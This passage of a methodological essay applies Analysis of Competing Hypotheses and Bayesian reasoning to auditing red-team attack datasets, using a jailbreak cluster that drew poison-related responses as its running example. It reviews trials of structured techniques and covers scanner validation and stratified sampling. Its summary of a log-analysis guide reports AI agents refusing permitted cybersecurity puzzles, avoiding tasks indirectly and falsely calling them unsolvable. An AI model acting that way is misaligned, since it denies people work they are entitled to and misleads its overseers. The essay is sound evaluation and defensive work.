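| One account wrote 340 of the 400 attempts | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Those 340 attempts differ by only a few words | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| The second reader upheld 17 of the 20 successes | 1 | −2 | 1 |
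| Other attackers succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The analyst fills in the table one row at a time. This is meant to prevent the usual habit of picking a favourite hypothesis and collecting whatever supports it. Heuer compares evidence that fits every hypothesis to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

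Step 4 is to reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that does not help to distinguish them. Here the analyst would move the first two rows to a separate list. The alarming transcript about poison is the most salient item in the cluster, but it does little to show which explanation is right, since a grader who mislabels most responses can still label one correctly.

### Reaching and reporting a conclusion

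In step 5, the analyst works down each column and tries to disprove the hypothesis. According to Heuer, the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and the pluses matter far less. On the numerical scale, analysts add up the negative ratings and ignore the positive ones. The template explanation ranks first with 0, followed by grader error with −2 and a real weakness with −4.

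Heuer calls this only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence. He writes that analysts must make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix. If they disagree with the result, they should look for a factor they left out and add it.

Step 6 is to ask what would happen if the most important evidence were wrong. The other attackers' 60 attempts count heavily against a real weakness, but they may be in the cluster only because they cover the same topic. If they used a different approach, the analyst should remove that row, and a real weakness would then tie with grader error at −2. The analyst should also check the second reader's verdicts, because a reader who doesn't know chemistry could make the same mistakes as the grader.

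Heuer also suggests noting how easily someone could have faked each item and whether they had a reason to. Attackers competing for prizes, for example, have a reason to produce responses that fool the grader.

Step 7 is to report how likely each hypothesis is, not just the most likely one. Heuer warns that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance. A useful report on this cluster would explain that the successes appear genuine and seem to depend on one wording, but that the evidence against a broader weakness comes mainly from 60 attempts.

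Step 8 is to specify in advance what evidence would change the conclusion, which makes that evidence harder to explain away later. Analysts of an attack dataset can often produce this evidence themselves with a direct test, which intelligence analysts can rarely run. For example, the team could have five people rewrite the attack in their own words and make 100 new attempts. About 30 successes would point to a real weakness, while about five would favour the template explanation.

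### What the scoring rule leaves out

Ignoring positive ratings can reverse the correct ranking. Suppose an analyst rates five pieces of evidence 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. ACH ranks B above A because it ignores A's four strong matches and counts only the negative ratings, which total −1 for B and −2 for A.

Bayes' rule uses all five items and requires the likelihood of each, meaning the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true. The likelihoods below are illustrative because ACH ratings do not correspond to particular probabilities.

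| Item | Rating for A | Likelihood under A | Rating for B | Likelihood under B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

If the items are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of seeing all five is the product of their likelihoods:

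A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0656

B: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0225

The evidence therefore favours A by about 2.9 to 1. If A and B were equally probable beforehand and are the only possibilities, the probability of A is now 0.0656 / (0.0656 + 0.0225), or about 0.74. The first four items together favour A by 8.7 to 1, which outweighs the last item's 3 to 1 in favour of B.

Other likelihoods could fit the same ratings and support ACH's choice of B. If the last item had a probability of 0.01 under A instead of 0.1, the evidence would favour B by about 3.4 to 1. At a probability of about 0.034, it would favour neither hypothesis. A single contradiction can therefore justify ACH's choice, but only if it is strong enough, and an analyst cannot tell whether it is from a rating of −2.

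Adding up penalties is not the problem in itself. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log score of H = log P(H) + log P(E₁ if H) + log P(E₂ if H) + …

The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and negative when it is smaller, so a hypothesis is penalized for every item it does not make certain. In natural logarithms, the first four items add 0.42 to A's penalty and 2.59 to B's, while the last adds 2.30 to A's and 1.20 to B's. A does better, with a total penalty of 2.72 compared with 3.79 for B. ACH gives a different answer because it adds no penalty to B for the four items that B predicted less well.

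The rating scale also compresses large differences. In the cluster example, if the approach worked 30% of the time for everyone, the other attackers' 60 attempts should have produced about 18 successes. If the attempts were independent, the chance of three or fewer would be about 1 in 650,000. That row gets a −2, only twice the penalty for one account having written most of the attempts, which is much weaker evidence because a few people write most of the attacks in many datasets. Heuer acknowledges that a single symbol cannot capture degrees of inconsistency.

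### Base rates and the meaning of consistency

ACH also differs from Bayes' rule in having no step for base rates, which show how common each explanation was before the new evidence arrived. Suppose A is a real weakness and B is grader error, and earlier audits of similar clusters found five grader errors for every real weakness. The odds of A start at 1 to 5. Evidence favouring A by 2.9 to 1 raises them only to 2.9 to 5, a probability of about 37%, so grader error is still more likely.

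Analysts can enter a base rate as another row in the matrix, but the procedure doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Dhami and colleagues warn that ACH may therefore encourage people to neglect base rates. In their experiment, 3 of the 25 analysts told to use ACH took account of the base rates they were given, compared with 13 of the 25 who were free to choose their own method.

Dhami and colleagues also object that ACH gives no criteria for rating evidence as consistent or inconsistent. One analyst might ask how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, while another asks how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Suppose 95% of real weaknesses produce a cluster with a high success rate, but only 10% of such clusters come from real weaknesses. The first analyst might then score the high success rate as 2 on the hypothesis of a real weakness, and the second might score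 it as −1, even though they agree on the facts.

A reader annotating a critical review of ACH on Hypothes.is (2024) suggests that this vagueness may do little harm, because people might naturally call evidence inconsistent with a hypothesis when they would expect it more under the rivals, which is roughly what a likelihood ratio measures. That is possible, but each rating would then depend on which rivals are on the list, so adding a hypothesis could require the analyst to revise the whole matrix.

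Heuer's original chapter offers a better answer: analysts can replace the symbols with numbers that estimate, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses this same probability, so the objection applies more to the usual scoring scale than to everything Heuer proposed.

### Counting one fact twice

The cluster matrix penalizes the hypothesis of a real weakness twice, once because one account wrote 340 attempts and again because those attempts share a wording. These two items may be largely the same evidence, since someone who writes 340 attempts of one kind will probably reuse some text, whichever explanation is right.

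For two related items, the correct calculation is:

P(both items if H) = P(first item if H) × P(second item if H and the first item)

Suppose each of two items, taken alone, favours the template explanation over a real weakness by 3 to 1. An analyst who starts at even odds and treats the items as independent would multiply the ratios to get 9 to 1, and so put the probability of a real weakness at 10%. If the second item adds nothing once the first is known, the correct probability is 25%.

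The same error affects a Bayesian calculation that wrongly assumes independence, and would affect the one for A and B if its items overlapped. But overlap is easy to miss when working through a matrix one row at a time. In an attack dataset, an analyst who gives every transcript its own row would count 340 copies of one attack as 340 pieces of evidence. A row should normally hold a summary, such as the number of successes by different attackers, and the analyst should merge related rows.

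Merging rows can change the ranking. If the analyst combines the two rows about the prolific account into one rated −1, and also removes the other attackers' 60 attempts, a real weakness scores −1 and ranks above grader error at −2. The judgment of which is more likely would then depend on how the analyst divided the facts into rows.

### Refutation and particular events

Heuer's emphasis on contradictions is based on the scientific principle of trying to refute hypotheses. Karl Popper, the philosopher most associated with this principle, was concerned with universal statements such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves but no number of white swans can prove.

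One genuine transcript can likewise refute the claim that a model never gives instructions for making a poison. But the three hypotheses about the cluster concern a particular set of attempts, and none of the evidence strictly refutes any of them. Even the second reader's verdicts don't, because the reader and the grader may have made the same mistakes.

When the hypotheses cover all the possibilities, their probabilities must add up to 1, so evidence against one of them is also evidence for the others taken together. An analyst who becomes less confident in grader error should become more confident that either a real weakness or a template is responsible.

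Heuer plays down support for a mainly practical reason. People easily collect evidence for a favourite hypothesis without noticing that it fits the alternatives equally well. The Hypothes.is notes suggest that the rule may be an attempt to counter this tendency, but add that it does not seem to appear in experiments on ACH. Step 4 already removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally. The positive ratings that remain can help distinguish the hypotheses, as the first four items do for A and B, but the scoring rule discards them.

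### ACH as a way to widen and record thinking

Defenders of ACH often reply that critics judge it by the wrong standard. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, calls structured techniques "thinking tools" and says their main value is better and more transparent reasoning, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A written record lets colleagues review an assessment once they learn what happened, which could improve later work.

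Comparing matrices can also help teams resolve disagreements. According to Heuer's 2007 talk, many CIA users preferred to use ACH for this purpose and found that it made arguments less personal. Suppose two analysts give the cluster identical ratings except in the last row, where one enters −2 for a real weakness and the other enters 0. They can see that they disagree about whether the other attackers used the same approach, and reading those 60 transcripts may settle it. Without the matrix, they might have argued about the whole conclusion.

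A little evidence suggests that structured techniques broaden analysis. Artner and colleagues examined a small sample of American intelligence publications and found that the minority using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. However, the analysts who chose these techniques may already have been more inclined to think broadly, or may have had more time. Considering more outcomes also does not guarantee better judgements about which is most likely.

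Another objection, which many analysts raised with Artner and colleagues, is that structured techniques take too long, although advocates reply that using them early saves time in editing and coordination. Three hypotheses and six items require 18 ratings, but seven hypotheses and 40 items require 280. A team could not reasonably do this for every cluster on a map, so it would have to reserve ACH for claims that are important or disputed.

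The defence works for the list of hypotheses, the search for missing evidence and the written record, but not for the scoring rule. Heuer's chapter states that ACH improves the odds of getting the right answer, and the 2007 talk describes the most likely hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it. These are claims about accuracy and probability, so it is fair to test them by those standards.

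Analysts can keep the matrix without relying on the totals. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, only 5 of the 25 analysts told to use ACH based their conclusions on inconsistent evidence alone. For an attack dataset, a team could put probabilities in the cells and estimate some of them from earlier clusters whose causes it had established. Without such records, the probabilities would be guesses, and the team should check whether its conclusion holds across a reasonable range of values.

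## What trials of structured techniques found

Experiments on ACH have not shown that it makes analysts more accurate. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found seven articles describing six experiments. It concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgements and may make them worse, although parts of it might help. David Mandel, who co-wrote the review, also worked on several of the experiments, so the review partly assesses his own work. Participants worked on problems about topics such as a ship explosion, fictional tribes and suspected gang members, and none of the experiments used an attack dataset.

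### The first trials

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in a paper that a military intelligence college published in 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found a significant advantage for ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), calls his results mixed because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not another.

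Folker's problems each had fewer than 20 items of evidence, so Cheikes and colleagues built a test with 60. Their 24 participants, all employees of a research company, considered what had caused an explosion on the American battleship Iowa in 1989. The possible causes were a crew member ramming the gunpowder in too hard, a spark from friction, or a device planted by the gun captain. The evidence arrived in four rounds. The early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, but by the end friction had the least evidence against it. Half the participants rated the evidence in an ACH matrix as they read.

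Participants gave more weight to items that supported what they already believed, although their beliefs did not affect whether they saw an item as supporting or contradicting a hypothesis. Similarly, an analyst who already believes a model has a weakness might agree that refusals in an attack dataset are evidence against it but treat each one as minor.

ACH reduced this bias only among the 12 participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts. According to Dhami and colleagues, the difference arose partly because the experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with. ACH did not appear to make either group more willing to switch hypotheses.

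Splitting 24 people by experience and method leaves about six in each group, which is too few to establish that ACH doesn't help analysts. The control group rated the evidence only after reading all 60 items, so timing might explain some of the difference. Because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) is a journal report of the same experiment, so the two reports count as one trial.

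Another small trial, with 27 junior engineers, compared ACH with two other techniques. ACH users did not consistently think of more hypotheses or choose better-supported ones. Dhami and colleagues point out that neither of the other techniques is mainly for testing hypotheses, and that some participants in the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it.

### A trial with 50 analysts and a known answer

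The trial of 50 UK intelligence analysts is more informative because its problem had a correct answer. The analysts had been in the job for an average of 14 months. A randomly chosen half learned ACH in a half-day session and then had to use it, while the others learned it only after the experiment. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports the analysts' final judgements, and Dhami and colleagues report how they worked.

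The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They had 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke and whether he had a job, and they knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

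The tribes' sizes, which are the base rates, make a large difference. Someone who handled the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the base rates would put Acanda first, at 36%, just ahead of Conda at 33%. Few of the analysts who used ACH accounted for the base rates.

| Result | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
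| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and true usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The clearest benefit of ACH was that its users were much better at judging which facts were useful, but this did not lead them to better conclusions. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working through a matrix row by row draws attention to the value of each fact, but the scoring rule gives analysts a poor way to combine them. In the control group, analysts who rated the facts well also made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), while the ACH group showed almost no such relationship (−0.10). With only 25 people in each group, the gap between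 those correlations could easily be due to chance, so the explanation is still a guess.

The evidence that ACH made the analysts less accurate is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error runs from 2 percentage points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so a large gain in accuracy on this problem is unlikely, but the interval also includes no difference. The difference between the totals of 177% and 154% could also be due to chance.

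Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the control group drew a matrix without being told to, and four others made a list. The trial therefore mostly compared ACH with structures that analysts had devised for themselves.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that ACH makes reasoning easier to audit. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine controls whose scoring the researchers could assess. Nine ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own revised matrix, so a colleague reading one of those matrices would have misunderstood how the analyst reached a decision.

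Most of the trained analysts ignored ACH's scoring rule, so the technique might work better if people followed it properly. Organizations don't always follow it either. The British defence intelligence manual tells analysts to score how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so supporting evidence counts. In another study, army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. A team that adopts ACH can expect similar departures, so trials of how people actually use it are probably the better guide to how well it will work.

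### Trials with uncertain evidence

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadians with university degrees six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check that called one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants whose reliability varied. The evidence was described in words because real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages. Participants first said what probability they attached to each description, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded from their own numbers.

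In one case, the participants' own estimates implied an average 71% chance that the suspect was a gang member. They put that chance at 67% and the chance of the alternative at 51%, which add up to 118%. After rescaling to 100%, the average for a gang member was 58%. Participants therefore changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of the measures the researchers compared. Its answers to pairs of cases with the same structure differed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 in the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

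ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. In their matrices, claims that were as likely to be false as true had about a third of the effect of claims that were certain to be true. The control group filled in no matrices, so the experiment cannot show whether people make this mistake less often without ACH. It also measured only whether judgements were consistent, not whether they were correct.

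Karvetski and Mandel summarize another of their experiments, in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious worsened the error. Warning analysts that many transcripts are copies of one attack may therefore not stop them from counting the copies separately.

Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment by Martha Whitesmith (2019), in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. Participants used the version of ACH taught to the UK's intelligence community to analyze a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. The trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The possibility that a source was lying had the most influence on how credible participants found the information, but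 this possibility matters less for stored transcripts.

In a trial by Maegherman and colleagues (2020), 191 law students investigated a fictional suspect. Some learned ACH, and the rest received information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate them, and their estimates of guilt did not differ. ACH therefore had little bias to correct. Only about a third of the students who had learned it reported using the matrix. Because every student received one form of help or the other, the trial cannot show whether either was better than no help.

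### Evidence in favour of structured techniques

Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques in 2017 and reached a much more favourable verdict, judging ACH effective and calling its evidence base "highly credible". Mandel and colleagues dispute this because the trials available at the time were small, often lacked suitable control groups and mostly did not measure accuracy. Their objection is convincing, and the larger trials since 2017 have not supported Coulthart's conclusion.

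Additions to ACH may improve analysts' written reasoning. Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015) tested a version that prompts users to state their conclusions and premises and to ask critical questions about them. In a trial with 20 students, those who used this version stated their assumptions more explicitly and searched more completely than those who used ordinary ACH. Their reasoning was also easier to repeat. Dhami and colleagues note that it is unclear whether such additions would reduce confirmation bias or improve accuracy.

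Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021) built some elements of ACH into a web application that gives analysts more freedom in how they work. The application has no matrix and counts supporting evidence when ranking hypotheses, so it lacks two of ACH's most distinctive features. Evidence for this kind of flexible support is therefore not evidence for ACH itself.

The choice of team members may matter more than the technique. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias when people worked alone or in groups with mixed views than in groups whose members started with similar beliefs, though bias remained in every group. All nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helped. A red team could apply this finding by having someone who doubts a claimed weakness review it alongside the person who proposed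 it.

### Whether analysts are as biased as ACH assumes

Some of the researchers who tested ACH suspect that it corrects a problem most analysts don't have. Dhami and Careless (2021) summarize their earlier survey of 113 UK analysts in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide*. The analysts said they used deliberate strategies more often than intuitive ones when clarifying what a customer wanted, processing data and communicating conclusions. The difference was not significant when they planned their work, obtained data or interpreted results, the stages where confirmation bias could do the most damage. The survey also relied on analysts' own reports, and people may not notice their biases.

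In one test, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets solved problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. Their pattern of answers, rather than self-reports, showed which evidence they had used. About 66% weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% used only supporting evidence, and 15% used only contradictory evidence, the approach ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who had weighed both sides changed their answers accordingly, compared with three of the nine who had used only contradictory evidence.

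A related experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university found more bias: 57% gave the answer that came from counting only supporting evidence. Participants were less likely to give this answer when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence was in columns, the reverse of ACH's layout. An analysis team could easily try that arrangement, although nobody appears to have tested it on attack datasets.

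Both experiments left out much of what makes confirmation bias a problem. Participants had no earlier conclusion to defend, did not have to search for evidence, and were told which hypotheses each item was consistent with. Analysts who already have a view may behave differently. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which pairs of army intelligence analysts predicted where an enemy would attack and then received 45 further reports. The reports supported the two most likely routes equally, but the analysts' confidence in their first choice tended to rise. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate deception.

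The research closest to reading an attack dataset suggests that searching causes serious problems of its own. Dhami and Careless describe an experiment by Emily Patterson and colleagues in which ten analysts worked on a simulated problem using a database of 2,000 documents. Each analyst opened between 4 and 29 documents, at most 1.5% of the total, and relied heavily on between one and four of them. They read the first documents more carefully and missed highly relevant ones, which led them to make inaccurate statements. Most trials of ACH skip this stage by giving everyone the same evidence, but an ACH matrix cannot correct for transcripts that the analyst never opened.

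### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues got much larger gains by adjusting the 50 analysts' probabilities after they had finished. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The researchers replaced each analyst's figures with the closest set that did. If none of the results is negative, this means removing an equal share of the excess from each probability:

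corrected probability = original probability − (total − 1) / number of hypotheses

In the paper's example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%. Taking 5 percentage points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

| Judgements | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers from 0% to 100% | 33 points |
| Individual analysts, uncorrected | 23 points |
| Individual analysts, corrected to add up | 15 points |
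| All 50 analysts, corrected and averaged | 9 points |

The correction alone reduced the error by 35%, and adding averaging brought the total reduction to 61%. A simpler correction, dividing each probability by the total, worked slightly better than subtracting, with an error of 13 points. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining just three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more consistent did not improve on a simple average.

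These gains are less impressive next to answers that need no analysis. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's even after the main correction. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have produced an error of about 9.5 points, almost as good as the corrected average of 50 analysts. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, because it pulled them towards 25% each. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random numbers, so the analysts' judgements contained some information that averaging made clearer.

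The same correction could apply to the earlier example of a cluster with an unusually high success rate. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance to a real weakness, 50% to grader error and 40% to one attacker's reused template. These add up to 150%, and the correction reduces them to about 43%, 33% and 23%. This makes the analyst's confidence more realistic, but it keeps the explanations in the same order, so it cannot help if the analyst has favoured the wrong one. The correction also requires that exactly one of the explanations is true. If the analyst thinks that a real weakness and frequent grader errors could both be present, forcing the probabilities to add up to 100% would be a mistake.

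Averaging works best when analysts make different mistakes. If their errors have the same typical size and a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of *n* analysts is:

error of the average = error of one analyst × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Averaging three analysts' probabilities makes the typical error 42% smaller than one analyst's if their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 18%, and adding more analysts could never bring it above 29%. Analysts should therefore write down their probabilities before seeing a scanner's label or each other's answers.

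Using ACH first may reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgements. Karvetski and Mandel report that in their related experiment, averages of the judgements people made before using ACH were more accurate than averages of those they made afterwards. The advantage grew with the size of the group. This may be because a shared procedure makes people's mistakes more alike.

Real forecasts provide some support for combining judgements. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Stastny and Lehner (2018) of a classified prediction market in which American intelligence analysts made forecasts. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis on the same questions. Participants could see the group's combined estimate, so the improvement may have come partly from learning from each other and not only from averaging.

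Organizations that keep records of past forecasts can also use them to correct analysts' confidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and that moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of this bias. A red team would need to check its own record before making the same adjustment. If only half of the weaknesses that its analysts call 80% likely turn out to be real, their probabilities need to move closer to 50%.

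### Training people to avoid bias

Training has reduced confirmation bias in some experiments. Dhami and colleagues cite Morewedge and colleagues (2015), who found that one session with an interactive video game reduced the bias immediately and that the effect lasted at least two months. The game measured players' bias, explained it with examples, and gave them practice and personal feedback.

Even if the training has a lasting effect, it may not transfer to other tasks. A player might learn to recognize confirmation bias in the game's exercises but still look only at successful attacks when reading a dataset. A red team could test for transfer by comparing the accuracy of trained and untrained analysts' claims about weaknesses.

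Teaching people to reason with counts has also helped. Karvetski and Mandel describe a study in which intelligence analysts judged the probabilities of two alternatives in each of eight problems and then chose between them. The share who consistently chose the alternative they had judged more probable rose from 53% to 83% after brief training with diagrams that split a group of cases into branches.

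For example, suppose a team has investigated 600 suspicious clusters and found that 100 came from real weaknesses and 500 from grader errors. A second reader had upheld most of the recorded successes in 90 of the real-weakness clusters and 50 of the grader-error clusters. If the second reader upholds most of the successes in a new cluster, the chance of a real weakness is 90 out of 140, or 64%. Showing the counts makes the base rate hard to overlook. This method would suit attack datasets well if the team has investigated enough earlier clusters.

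Asking people to consider the opposite takes less preparation. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that people discounted contrary evidence less when they imagined how they would have responded if it had pointed the other way. An analyst who wants to dismiss a refusal because the attacker was clumsy could ask whether they would have counted an equally clumsy attack that succeeded.

### How far the results apply to attack datasets

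Mandel and colleagues accept that their problem about tribes was much tidier than real intelligence work, but argue that a technique that does not help on a simple problem is unlikely to help on a harder one. This is reasonable for the scoring rule but less so for the rest of ACH. ACH is also meant to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss, and it cannot do this when researchers supply the full list. In the trial of 50 analysts, 48 identified all four hypotheses, so there was almost no room for improvement.

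Most other trials also gave participants the hypotheses, so they provide little evidence about whether ACH would help a red team think of grader error or a reused template before accepting that a model has a real weakness. The trial with junior engineers counted the hypotheses participants generated, but it was too small and poorly controlled to settle the question.

The difference in subject matter may be less important. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis, found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. The amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably did affect how strongly the order of evidence influenced people. Attack datasets contain far more material than any trial of ACH has used, so the order of evidence could have a considerably stronger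 or weaker influence there.

Judging ACH by accuracy alone is easier to justify for attack datasets than for intelligence questions. A team that still has access to the same version of the model can often check a claimed weakness with new attempts within days, while the truth about an intelligence question may stay unknown for years.

A red team could use this to run a better trial than any of those on ACH. Analysts would work with or without a technique and state the probability that each claimed weakness will hold up. Other people would then test the claims without knowing who had made them or what probability the analyst had given. The team could score each probability with the Brier score:

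score = (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the weakness holds up and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a claim an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it holds up and 0.64 if it fails. The team would need to decide in advance what counts as holding up, such as a success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than with the same requests in their original form.

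A trial that assigned each analyst to one method would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, roughly the size that Mandel and colleagues observed. Few red teams have that many analysts, but a smaller team could have each person assess dozens of claims, using the technique for a random half of them. The team would have to allow for carryover, because someone who has just used ACH may keep listing rival explanations when assessing claims without it.

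## Review procedures for large attack datasets

ACH and similar techniques help only once an analyst has evidence to weigh. In an attack dataset, bias can enter earlier, through which transcripts people read, how they label them, and what they already know when they start. Review procedures are meant to control these steps. Hardly anyone has tested such procedures on attack transcripts, so most of the evidence comes from studies of scanners and from forensic science.

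### From first reading to validated scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* is a practical guide to finding patterns in records of what AI systems did. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the evaluation group METR and several other organizations. The steps are to define the purpose, organize the records, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results.

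In their running example, AI agents scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity puzzles. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agents sometimes called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The scores therefore partly reflected what the agents were willing to do, so the researchers decided to measure refusals.

The researchers' first scanner searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. They replaced it with a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). The new scanner read whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later, which in an attack dataset would often be a successful attack. In early runs on 10 and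 then 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes continued the puzzle in the transcript instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions.

They then compared a scanner's verdicts with human labels on 400 transcripts. The F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998, and 99% of the four-way labels matched. While reviewing the results, they noticed agents that gave up and claimed a puzzle was unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behavior and retested the scanner on the same validation set.

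Dubois and colleagues advise that people who label a validation set should ideally not know the scanner's verdicts or the results the researcher expects. In their own example, the researcher labeled the set, on the grounds that refusal is relatively objective. They later changed the definition, which suggests that refusal was less clear-cut than they had assumed. The second check reused the transcripts that had prompted the change, so it could not show how well the new definition works on unfamiliar cases. A team can avoid this by setting aside a second group of transcripts that nobody reads until the scanner is final.

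The guide collects current practice but does not test it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments, and they list the right size for a validation set as an open question. Some of their advice addresses biases directly. An "other" category lets the scanner record types of failure that nobody expected. Requiring the scanner to cite the relevant lines helps expose false claims, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

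### Reading what the scanner did not flag

To measure how many successful attacks a scanner misses, a team must also read transcripts that the scanner did not flag. For example, if a scanner flags 1,000 of 100,000 attempts as successful, the team could read 200 random transcripts from the flagged group and 200 from the other 99,000.

| Group | Attempts | Read | Real successes found | Estimated successes in group |
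|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 200 | 2 | 990 |

To estimate each group's total, the team multiplies its size by the share of successes in its sample:

(1,000 × 160/200) + (99,000 × 2/200) = 800 + 990 = 1,790

The scanner is right 80% of the time when it flags something, but it appears to have caught only about 45% of the successful attacks (800 of 1,790). If the team forgot to weight the groups, it would report a success rate of 40.5% (162 of 400) instead of 1.8%.

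The estimate of 990 is based on two transcripts, and its 95% interval runs from about 120 to 3,500. Recall could therefore be from about 19% to 87%, so the scanner may have caught more successes than it missed. If the team read 2,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 successes, the interval would narrow to about 600 to 1,500. The extra reading would take 30 hours at one minute per transcript.

Labeling errors affect the estimated total more in the unflagged group, where each transcript represents 495 others, compared with five in the flagged group. One mistaken success would raise the total by 495, so a second reader should check every success found in the unflagged group. Readers may also miss rare successes, as the radiologists missed rare cancers. Shuffling all 400 transcripts together and hiding the flags would help with both problems, because about 40% of the pile would be successes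 and readers wouldn't know which transcripts the scanner had flagged.

This stratified sampling works even when the scanner is poor. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. Random sampling within each group and correct weighting make the estimate valid, even if the stated confidence is inaccurate. Without random sampling, the 400 labels would prove only that the dataset contains between 162 and 99,762 successes. An analyst who chose 200 unflagged transcripts because they looked interesting could conclude little more than that about the total.

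In one real example, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) sorted 46,479 translated passages by estimated risk. A panel of language models found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest passages and in 6.9% of the full sample, which deliberately included many risky ones. After weighting to correct for this, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%, or about 1,360 passages. The 500 riskiest contained 140 of these, so someone who read only those 500 would have missed about nine-tenths of the passages with major errors.

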